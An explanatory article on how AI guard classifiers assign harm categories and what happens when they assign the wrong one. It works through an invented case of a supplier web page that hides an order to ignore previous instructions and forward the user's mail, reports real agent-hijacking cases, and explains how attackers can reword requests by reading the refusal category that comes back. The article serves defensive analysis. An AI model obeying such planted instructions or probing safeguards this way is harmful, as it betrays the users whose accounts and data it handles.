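# The cost of sending a harmful input to the wrong harm category

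## What a wrong harm category is, and when it matters

Most companies that offer an AI assistant run other software around the model to catch inputs and outputs that could do harm. The basic component is a guard classifier, usually a smaller model that reads text and judges whether it is harmful. *SoK*, a survey of such guards (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines one as a checkpoint that either allows or blocks text. Many guards now also assign a harm category, which is the predicted type of harm or attack, such as cyber misuse. Another component, the router, uses this category to choose a response. The system may refuse, hand the request to a weaker model (a fallback), stop the assistant from using tools while still letting it write (tool lockdown), run code in an isolated environment (sandboxing) or pass the case to a human reviewer. The classifiers, rules and reviewers together make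 up the guard stack.

In a system of this kind, the classifier can correctly identify an input as harmful but get the kind of harm wrong, so the router picks a response meant for a different kind of harm. This is a wrong-category error, which a plain allow-or-block filter cannot make.

### A supplier's web page

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can browse the web and use her mailbox. She asks it to compare the prices on a supplier's page with last month's order. The page contains an ordinary price list and, in source code that browsers don't display, a command for any AI that reads it to ignore previous instructions and forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. When the assistant fetches the page, the hidden command enters the conversation alongside the worker's request.

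The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model reads and intended to take over its behaviour. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a similar attack, an email meant to make the agent forward tax documents when the user has only asked for a summary of unread mail. The post also describes an attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, in which a planted email led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf when the user asked for an out-of-office reply.

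In the invented case, the guard flags the conversation as harmful but assigns it the category jailbreak, an attempt by the user to make a model break its own rules. The response to a jailbreak is to refuse the user's request, so the assistant refuses. No mail leaves the mailbox on this turn, which would count as a successfully blocked attack, but the worker, who has done nothing wrong, does not get her price comparison.

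Then she tries again, with the page's text still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page, tells developers who build on its Claude models to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. But someone who believes the trouble was a jailbreak will reword the user's request and leave the page's text in place. The guard may well flag the conversation again, and the worker will get a second refusal. Or the new wording may bring the conversation just under the guard's threshold, and the model will read the hidden order with the mail tool still switched on.

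Some injections are designed to take effect in a later turn. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a line on an invoice that asks for the invoice to go to the attacker only if the user asks to pay it. The line has no effect when the user asks for a summary, but it can take effect if the user asks to pay later in the same session. Some evidence also suggests that planted instructions do not fade by themselves. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, found that they still shaped the output of Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, ten turns later in all ten trials. Those instructions came in through channels such as system prompts and tool registrations, not through a web page, so the result applies only loosely to the supplier's page.

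If the guard had named the right category, a better response would have been available. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for tool-using agents, replaces injected passages in fetched data with an inert placeholder. When a passage addresses the agent, as the supplier's does, *SPILLWAY* removes everything from that passage to the end of the fetched text and keeps the data before it. If the hidden line came after the price list, the worker would have had her prices, and the next turn would have started without the hidden instruction.

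Attacks this targeted have so far been rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses plus two smaller sources and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, like the supplier's, but only 13 tried to extract data. Google's 2026 search of the public web also found few attempts at data theft, and those were crude, though its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither search covered private mailboxes or shared documents.

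### Why a guard would confuse the two attacks

A jailbreak and a prompt injection differ in who wrote the hostile text. In Google's distinction, a jailbreak is a user attacking the model's rules, and a prompt injection is a third party attacking the user through something the model reads. A guard that receives the whole conversation as one block of text, with no record of where each part came from, can only use the wording to tell them apart.

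Wording is a poor way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found that 43% of the injections on web pages use jailbreak-style language, and that almost all of them try to replace the model's current task, typically by opening with an order to ignore all previous instructions. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) presents a guard that treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate classes, but it gives the same kind of order as an example of what marks a jailbreak. By that test, the supplier's page contains a jailbreak. The standard lists do not help much either. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two widely used catalogues of attacks, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. That may be reasonable for a catalogue, but the right response depends on who wrote the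 instruction, since that determines whether to distrust the user's message or the page.

Even whether an input is harmful at all can depend on context. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that obeys this sentence has strayed from its task if the user asked for a summary, but the sentence is a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the document says.

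### Three kinds of error

A confusion matrix counts how often a guard assigned each category to inputs from each true category. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 inputs to an assistant like the worker's.

| True category | Assigned benign | Assigned jailbreak | Assigned prompt injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 870 (correct) | 20 (false alarm) | 10 (false alarm) | 900 |
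| Jailbreak | 6 (missed detection) | 48 (correct) | 6 (wrong category) | 60 |
| Prompt injection | 8 (missed detection) | 12 (wrong category) | 20 (correct) | 40 |

A missed detection is a harmful input that the guard classifies as benign, and there are 14 of them in the first column. A false alarm is a benign input that the guard classifies as harmful, and there are 30 of those. Text about attacks is a common source of false alarms. When Google ran a naive search for injections on the web, most of the hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about injections. The remaining 18 errors are wrong-category errors, and the supplier's page is one of the twelve in the bottom row.

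Those 18 would not affect most published scores. A "harmful or not" score merges the two harmful rows, and likewise the two harmful columns, so the guard catches 86 of 100 harmful inputs (86%) and raises false alarms on 30 of 900 benign ones (3.3%). A second guard that missed the same 14 inputs and raised the same 30 false alarms, but named the right category for all 86 inputs it caught, would get the same score. However, it would give the injection response to 32 of the 40 injections, compared with 20 for the first guard.

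The usual measures do not change when a guard swaps one harm category for another. Wang and colleagues, for example, score guards on security by the share of attacks that succeed and the share that get past the guard, and on utility by the share of benign requests that the guard flags. Datta and Rajasekar's guard has separate outputs for jailbreak and prompt injection, but they merge the two into a single "malicious" class for scoring because most of the available benchmarks do not distinguish them. Their published accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well the guard tells the two attacks apart.

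### When the error costs something

A wrong category matters only if it changes what a person or system does, now or later. Let r(c) be the response that the router selects for category c, and suppose the guard assigns category a to an input whose true category is b. If r(a) = r(b), the input gets the same response it would have got with the right label. If nobody uses the recorded category afterwards either, the error does no harm. For example, a filter that refuses everything it flags and keeps no record can confuse jailbreaks with injections without making anyone worse off.

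The worker would still lose her price comparison under such a filter, but the cause would be the policy of refusing everything, and a perfect classifier would not have prevented it. The loss is due to the wrong label only if the system had a better response for injections and the label kept the router from choosing it. Deployed systems do vary their responses by category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, for example, describes a system in which the category determines whether another model takes over a refused request and whether the customer pays for the refusal.

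A wrong category can do immediate damage only if the right one would have led to a different response, and even then it may do little or none. If one category leads to refusal and the other to a human reviewer who then refuses, the mistake causes a delay and takes some of the reviewer's time, but perhaps nothing else. Confusing two categories can also matter much more in one direction than in the other. Suppose a user writes a jailbreak to get working malware out of the assistant, and the guard assigns it to prompt injection. The router locks the tools and cleans the fetched pages. Neither step affects the user's own message, so the model, which can still write text, may write the malware. In the supplier case, where the mistake went the other way, the refusal at least held the mail back for a turn.

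The later uses of a category are easier to overlook, and they can make an error harmful even when r(a) = r(b). Say the company in the invented case refuses jailbreaks and injections alike, but keeps records. The worker's account now shows an attempted jailbreak, and if a few of those lead to a suspension, she is closer to one because she opened a supplier's website. Her case goes into the review queue for abusive users, and the security team, which could have blocked the page for every other customer, never sees it. If she appeals, she has to justify her request, though the injection came from the page. The monthly statistics count one jailbreak too many and one injection too few. A single error like this hardly matters to the statistics, but if the guard makes it regularly (12 times in 40, in the table above), the company will underestimate how often hostile pages reach its assistant, and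 may work on the wrong defence.

### Inputs that belong to several categories

The table simplifies by giving each input exactly one true category. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,460 conversations under a scheme of 15 unsafe categories and found that 35.17% of the unsafe conversations fall into more than one category. They therefore define a guard's output as a safe or unsafe verdict plus a set of categories, and score the two separately.

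When a guard can assign several categories to one input, it can err by leaving one out. Suppose a web page hides an order for a coding agent to write and run a piece of malware. That is both a prompt injection and cyber misuse. If the guard flags only cyber misuse, its label is correct but incomplete, and the router may pass the conversation to a weaker model with the page still in it. This could make things slightly worse. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on pages with injections and found the highest rate of compliance, up to 8%, among the smaller ones, though a fallback model need not be small in that sense. A guard can also err by adding a category that does not belong, which can lock tools that the user's task needs. As before, a missing or extra category matters only if correcting it would change the response or a record that somebody uses.

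The true set is also sometimes open to dispute. Mo and colleagues first had three language models from different companies label each conversation with a verdict and a set of categories. The models' labels matched on both for 20,133 conversations, and human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%. Some of the mismatches will have been plain mistakes by one of the models, but when a conversation is on the border between two categories, an "error" in a confusion matrix can be a label that another careful annotator would have accepted.

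## How commercial models respond by harm category

Anthropic and OpenAI both document what happens after one of their classifiers flags a request, and in both systems the harm category affects the outcome. Anthropic's system is easier to follow because its developer documentation lists the categories and the rules that depend on them.

### Anthropic's refusal categories and fallback models

When software calls one of the newer Claude models through Anthropic's API, safety classifiers check each request and the model's output. If a classifier flags either one, the model declines, and the API returns an ordinary reply marked as a refusal. The reply includes one of five categories that Anthropic defines, or an empty category field if none of them fits.

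If the developer has set up no fallback, the refusal stands. In the default-routing mode, the API reruns the request within the same call, using the model that Anthropic recommends for the reported category. Some categories have no recommended model, and for those the refusal also stands. Developers can also list up to three fallback models of their own, which the API tries in order regardless of category.

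Users of Anthropic's own apps get a similar arrangement without setting anything up. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the app switches models automatically unless the user turns this off, and shows a notice identifying the model that answered.

The table gives the fallbacks for two models. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when it came out in June 2026, and Opus 5.5 is in the tier below.

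| Reported category | What it covers | Fallback from Fable 5 | Fallback from Opus 5.5 | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Unspecified | Opus 5 | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | None | None | Yes |
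| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Unspecified | Unspecified | No |
| (empty) | No named category | Unspecified | Unspecified | No |

Some cells are unspecified because Anthropic routes requests on its own servers and does not publish the routing model by model through the API. The Fable 5 column combines two announcements. At launch, flagged topics went to Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Biology has since moved to Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus models for offensive cybersecurity and for much of dual-use biology, meaning work that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, still has strong safeguards in both areas (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but it is unclear whether its flagged requests go to the same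 models as before.

A cyber request goes to an older model than a biology request does because Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, according to what the model can do in that area. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 in every area, and Anthropic gave it its own cyber classifiers, which pass flagged requests down to Opus 4.8. In biology, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 falls well short of Fable 5 on long research tasks, so it has roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8 and no fallback. A model can therefore be a more cautious choice for one category than for another.

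Even a correctly chosen fallback does not always stop the harm. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that every successful attack in the company's own evaluations ran on the fallback model. Some of this risk is accepted by design, because the request may still get an answer, but from a model that Anthropic expects to be less useful to an attacker.

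### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic can also redraw the boundary of a category, as it did for biology. It deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Harmful and beneficial work in biology often look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, while a blocked question mostly frustrates the person who asked it. It also reasoned that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

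On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin.

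The 85% figure mostly reflects false alarms. But a very broad classifier probably also produces wrong categories, since it can fire on requests that are harmful for a different reason. For example, a request for malware that attacks a hospital's gene sequencers is full of biological vocabulary, so a classifier that blocks nearly all of biology could well fire on it. The refusal can include only one category, so if both the biology and cyber classifiers fire, the developer sees only one of them.

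### What a wrong category would do in Anthropic's system

The consequences below are inferred from the documented rules, not from reported incidents. Biology and cybersecurity are very different subjects, so most confusions between them should involve requests like the gene sequencer one.

If Fable 5 receives that request and labels its refusal bio, default routing sends the request to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which gives the attacker a more capable model. Opus 5 runs its own cyber classifiers, which look for activity including exploit generation and penetration testing, so they may well detect the request as a cyber one. They may also let it through. Anthropic warns Fable users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work, so Fable's checks are probably stricter than Opus 5's.

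It would probably not be very bad if Opus 5 answered a harmful input sent to the wrong category. An attacker can already select Opus 5 from the start and face the same classifiers, so the wrong category gives them little they couldn't already get. The attacker might gain something if the refusal comes partway through a streamed answer. The fallback model then continues from the text the first model had already written, and Opus 5 might do more with Fable's opening than Opus 4.8 would, but this gain seems minor.

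The opposite mistake hurts legitimate users. If a toxicologist's question is misclassified as cyber, Opus 4.8 answers it, even though Opus 5 would have been allowed to give a better answer. This doesn't weaken security, because the two models have similar biology safeguards.

Confusing reasoning_extraction with another category changes the outcome more, because reasoning_extraction has no fallback. Anthropic says these refusals usually come from prompts that ask the model to put its reasoning in the output, for example in a field of a structured reply, and advises developers to change the prompt. If the classifier was actually reacting to exploit code in the same request, a developer who follows this advice will delete a harmless field and may well be refused again. Under the correct category, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which might have answered it. In the reverse case, an attempt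 to extract Fable's reasoning is classified as cyber and goes to Opus 4.8. The API drops Fable's stored reasoning before a model such as Opus 4.8 can read it, so an attacker could obtain at most the weaker model's own reasoning.

A wrong fallback can affect later turns in a conversation. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests straight to the model that took over, provided those requests also have fallbacks enabled. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and uses it to avoid paying for another attempt that would predictably fail. The original model does not run on those turns, so its classifiers cannot assign a better category. The later replies also carry no fallback marker, because no model declined anything on those turns, so a developer looking for the cause has to go back to the first refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the switch lasts for the rest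 of the conversation unless the user picks the stronger model again.

Anthropic charges nothing for a refusal that arrives before any output if its category is cyber, but charges the normal rate if its category is bio. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a coding agent that sends a conversation of 200,000 tokens would pay $2 for a refusal misclassified as bio, ignoring any discount for cached text. The fallback's answer costs extra. Anthropic charges for refusals in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and chose those categories because it measures few false positives there. If that measurement is right, benign requests of other kinds are seldom classified as bio, but it is much weaker evidence about how often harmful cyber requests are.

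The free categories also help attackers. The API returns the category to whoever sent the request, so an attacker can try different wordings and learn which label each gets. In the cyber category, these attempts are free when the refusal comes before any output, though they still count against the account's rate limits.

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for security professionals and life-sciences organisations, and each loosens the safeguards in its own area. A penetration tester whose request is refused as biology may apply to the wrong programme. A tester who already has cyber access could still be blocked by the biology classifier, since verification in one field presumably does not lift the checks in the other. Access also varies by model, and the cyber programme covers Opus 5 but not yet Opus 5.5.

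Overall, the routing in the table handles harmful requests fairly well even when the classifier reports the wrong category, because the known outcomes are all either a refusal or a less capable model with its own checks. Wrong categories seem to mostly affect legitimate users, who get a weaker answer, a wrong bill or unhelpful advice. False alarms affect them too. The same blogger estimates that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, all lost on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

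The supplier's page from the invented example fits poorly into this scheme because none of the five categories is prompt injection. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including web results, files and connected services, so a page can trigger a fallback even when the user typed nothing unusual. If the hidden line triggered a classifier, the refusal would be labeled with some other harm or none, and the line would stay in the conversation.

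### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers the first model the company rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI monitors the model's conversations in two domains. One is cybersecurity, and the other is biology and chemistry.

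The first stage is a fast topic classifier. It only determines whether a conversation relates to one of the two domains, so a question about vaccines can pass to the next stage as easily as one about weapons. OpenAI runs several such classifiers in parallel, some of which use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the next stage.

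The second stage is a reasoning model trained for safety decisions. After Astra generates a response, this model determines which part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the response belongs to, if any, and blocks it if that part counts as high risk. For some higher-risk uses, the system also checks activations during generation. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

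The effect of a wrong topic label depends on how much of the taxonomy the reasoning model uses in the second stage. If it compares every flagged response with the whole taxonomy, a cyber conversation mislabeled as biology can still get a cyber verdict. If it receives only the part that matches the topic, it would look for biological harm, find none and let the response through, resulting in a missed detection. OpenAI describes a shared design for both domains but does not specify how much of the taxonomy the model receives. A more certain weakness is that a conversation no topic classifier flags never reaches the second stage unless the check during generation catches it.

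If the reasoning model itself picks the wrong category, it still blocks the response, but the mistake can affect what OpenAI does about the account. Accounts that cross a threshold in either biology or cybersecurity can face closer automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend the account. Several of these measures help only if the domain is right, since withdrawing biology capabilities would not stop someone from preparing a cyberattack on a bank.

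Some rules also depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs separate trusted-access programmes for security work and for biology research. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% of the test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. Neither programme turns off monitoring or allows the highest-risk help. A vetted defender could therefore lose much of the extra help that Daybreak Blue provides if the monitor files legitimate exploit work under a category that the permission does not cover.

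SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra's biology safeguards as a whole stack, not only the monitor. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that should be refused (its recall), up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. The share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means about five times as many false alarms. SecureBio counted both outright blocks and evasive answers by the model as refusals. OpenAI reports that the second-stage reasoning model performs about as well offline as the one for GPT-5.5.

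The smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, use the safeguards that OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 family. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards as deliberately conservative. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because this also interferes with harmless work, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let users easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the user decides whether to switch models.

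OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra to catch the model doing things the user did not ask for. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs such as an unauthorised transfer of sensitive data. When it finds something serious, it can pause the conversation, and in some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. This response would suit the worker in the invented example. If the assistant started to forward her mail, the monitor would only have to detect that she had not asked for this, without tracing the idea to the supplier's page. But the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so some of the mail could be sent before it steps in.

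### Conversations with people in distress

For the harms discussed so far, a refusal at worst inconveniences someone with a legitimate purpose. But a bare refusal can harm a person who is thinking about suicide, because it turns them away when they need help. Companies have therefore built a different kind of response for these conversations.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This routing is meant to give a more careful, better answer, whereas flagged cyber and biology requests go to a weaker model so that the answer is less useful. Anthropic added a classifier for suicide and self-harm to Claude.ai, which triggers a banner pointing the user to helplines, trained professionals and resources in their country.

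In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on self-harm and violence, typically no single message revealed the danger. The model had to recognize it from the whole conversation and respond in a way that calmed the situation. OpenAI also tested the model with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations.

Suppose that someone in this state asks about the effects of a poison, and the system classifies the question as a biology request. If the category alone determined the response, the person would get either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model with a notice about the switch, and neither would include a helpline. This error looks more serious than any of the confusions between cyber and biology above.

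Anthropic's design may avoid part of the problem because it runs several classifiers at once, each for its own type of harm. A conversation can be flagged for both biology and self-harm, so the banner can appear alongside whatever the biology safeguard does. A system that assigned each conversation to only one category would have to choose between the two responses. Showing the banner by mistake also does little harm. Anthropic designed its self-harm classifier to flag fictional scenarios about suicide too, so a novelist may see a helpline number they don't need, but they can carry on writing.

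### Anthropic's self-assessment

All of these checks act while the user waits or soon after. Anthropic also uses harm categories in the background, to decide which conversations its staff should look at. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives its reason in one sentence.

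The method needs little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, the method adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, whereas a separate safety model that rereads everything can take up nearly a quarter of the computing power. The user does not see the exchange, and it does not become part of the conversation.

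On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages are measured against the classifier's flags, so they do not account for harmful conversations that both missed. In a test of four model sizes at the same false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

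Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that one in every thousand conversations is harmful. Out of a million, the method would correctly flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones, but it would also flag about 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be only about 7%. No team could read all the flagged conversations, so the priority score matters a lot. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and passes on the accounts that collect several high-priority flags in a day.

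Anthropic kept the method in the background because attackers can adapt to a live filter. When researchers used the method to block messages live, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%. Attackers can see which message was blocked and reword it until something works. A silent flag gives them no such feedback, unlike the API's refusals, which include a category.

The 78% and 94% figures count flags, not labels, so they do not measure how well the method names the kind of harm. Anthropic does train Claude to do this. Claude first learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then practised in simulated conversations where it earned credit on six points. Two of these were choosing the right category and the right subcategory, and another was how close its priority score came to the stronger model's. As 凤凰网 describes the scheme, the category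 is marked either right or wrong, with no credit for being close, and the article mentions no extra penalty for the confusions that would do the most damage.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing category. It flagged nearly as many of these conversations as before, including more than 80% for fraud. This is a good result for detection, but a model that has never seen an example labelled as fraud may well flag a fraudulent conversation as harmful and put it in a neighbouring category.

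In this use, a wrong category should usually be less serious than a wrong priority. The user has already received the reply, so the label cannot change it, and a reviewer who opens the case can correct the label. A case with too low a priority may never reach a reviewer. After the review, the category matters again because it determines whom Anthropic contacts and what it does. In one investigation, Anthropic used self-assessment to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and submitted the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

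## How guards for tool-using agents separate attacks

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's categories describe a subject, such as biology or malware. Once an assistant can browse, send mail and run commands, the best response also depends on where the hostile text came from. Several companies offer guard products for such assistants, called agents, which differ a lot in how well they preserve information about the text's source.

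### Why the source matters

When the user wrote the hostile instruction, there is usually no legitimate task to complete, so refusing does little harm. When the instruction came from a web page, the user still has a task worth finishing, so the assistant should leave out the page, or at least the hostile part of it, work without the tools the instruction would have used, and answer from what remains. In the invented case, the worker would get her price comparison, and the mail tool would stay off while the assistant wrote it.

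Hostile code does its damage when a computer runs it. Suppose the supplier also offers a small script that turns its price list into a spreadsheet but also copies any passwords it finds to an outside server. The script doesn't need to contain any instructions to an AI, so a guard that looks for hostile instructions could easily let it through. If the script ran in a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection, it could still produce the spreadsheet but couldn't steal any passwords.

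The table shows what each response stops for each attack, and what it leaves open.

| Response | Jailbreak by the user | Prompt injection in a page or file | Hostile code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Stops this attempt, but the user can reword it | Stops the action for now, but the user loses the task and the hostile text may stay in the conversation | Stops the assistant from running it, but the user loses the task |
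| Fall back to a weaker model | Makes the answer less useful, but may still give one | Leaves the hostile text in place, and the new model may obey it | Does not limit what the code can do |
| Remove the hostile material and continue | Does nothing if the guard cleans only fetched pages | Stops the attack if the guard finds all of it, and saves the task | Works if the guard deletes the code before anything runs it |
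| Lock the tools | Stops harmful actions, but not harmful text | Stops actions such as forwarding mail, but not a slanted answer | Stops the assistant from running it, but the user may run it by hand |
| Sandbox | Does little about harmful text | Contains commands, but not tools that reach real accounts | Contains the damage, except to whatever the sandbox can reach |
| Ask a person to approve the action | Works only if the person is not the attacker | Works well if the user gets a clear question | Works only if the person can tell what the code does |

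Sandboxing depends heavily on assigning the input to the right category. It confines the supplier's script but would do little about the hidden line, because a mail tool has to reach the real mailbox to be useful.

Tool lockdown has a different gap because some injections work without tools. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), which describes an early guard model, gives as its example of an injection an instruction on a website to recommend one product over all others. If the model obeyed it, the worker could still get a comparison that favors the supplier. Removing the instruction would prevent this.

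### Four guard products

Four widely used products divide the work of detecting attacks differently. Prompt Shields is part of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. LlamaFirewall is an open-source framework from Meta, which was already using it in production when Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) presented it in *LlamaFirewall*. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (AWS, *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*) and Model Armor (Google Cloud, *Model Armor overview*) are cloud services.

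| Product | Attacks with their own detector | Output | What the developer can set | When two detectors fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | User attacks; document attacks | Yes or no for the user's prompt and for each document | Annotate or block, separately for each attack | Each reports its own result, and presumably either can block |
| LlamaFirewall | Known attack wording; an agent that strays from the user's goal; insecure code | Allow, block or require a human, with a reason and a score | Which scanners run on which type of message | One decision comes back, and Meta's usage guide gives no rule for combining them |
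| Bedrock Guardrails | None: one filter for jailbreak, prompt injection and prompt leakage | Whether the text is a prompt attack | One strength, and either block or detect only | Cannot happen between these attacks |
| Model Armor | None: one filter for jailbreak and prompt injection | Whether the text matches at the chosen confidence | One confidence threshold, and either inspect only or inspect and block | Cannot happen between these attacks; if other filters also fire, the result lists each one |

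Microsoft separates the two attacks by source. It lists four techniques for user attacks, including role-play and orders to ignore the rules, and all four also appear in its list for documents. The same sentence therefore counts as a user attack in the prompt and as a document attack in a web page, so a guard that works from the wording alone cannot tell the two apart. The Prompt Shields interface also returns a separate verdict for each document, so a developer could drop the supplier's page and keep last month's order. The developer has to write that step, because the only built-in actions are blocking and annotating, and annotating reports the attack but lets the text through.

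This all depends on the application submitting the page as a document. If the application pastes the page into the user's prompt, the detector for user attacks will examine it, and the worker will get the blame for the supplier's hidden line. Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning to reduce false alarms. This is reasonable for a company's own files, but riskier for a regular supplier's website, which someone could hack.

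Microsoft's spotlighting feature re-encodes every document so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's words. This does not depend on a detector classifying the attack correctly. The feature is in preview and off by default, and it makes documents longer, sometimes too long for the model.

In LlamaFirewall, the developer assigns scanners to message types (user, system, tool, assistant or memory). This can preserve information about where an input came from, but only if the developer assigns scanners to the right types. The example in Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* scans only user and system messages. A developer who copied it into a browsing agent would leave web pages unchecked if they arrive as tool messages.

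The scanner in that tutorial, PromptGuard, used to have separate labels for the two attacks. Meta reasoned in 2024 that users should be free to phrase requests as they like, so developers would check user messages only for the jailbreak label. Text from third parties should not contain instructions to the model, so developers would check it for both labels. But the labels still described wording, and Meta noted that the model would label an injection a jailbreak if it used a jailbreak technique, as injections often do. The supplier's order to ignore previous instructions therefore counted as a jailbreak even when the classifier worked perfectly.

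PromptGuard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta found the injection label "too broad to be useful", according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. The new model flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whoever wrote it. On Meta's private test set, the larger version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first PromptGuard. Meta credits the gain to a new training objective, so it is not evidence that merging the labels helped.

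The narrower definition leaves out the polite request to recommend a product, which does not try to override anything. Another LlamaFirewall scanner, AlignmentCheck, may catch the effect of such a request. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, it inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has departed from the user's goal. If the assistant started planning to forward the worker's mail, AlignmentCheck could flag the plan without needing a label for the page. The third main scanner, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code that the model writes. It does not isolate the code, so the developer still has to provide the sandbox for the supplier's script.

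Amazon uses the word "injection" differently. Its example is a bank customer who tells the bank's assistant to forget everything earlier, act as a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Microsoft, which separates attacks by source, would count this as a user attack because the instruction comes from the user. Amazon defines all three of its types of prompt attack as user prompts, including prompt leakage (getting the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions). A developer who combines reports from the two companies' guards would therefore have to translate the labels first.

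When an application calls a model through the InvokeModel operation, Bedrock also relies on the developer to put tags around the user's input, and the filter ignores untagged text when it looks for prompt attacks. If the developer tags only the worker's request, the filter never checks the supplier's page for them. If the tags enclose the page too, the filter may catch the hidden line, but it will report a generic prompt attack. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random tag ending for every request, because an attacker who can predict the tag could close it early and put hostile text outside the checked area.

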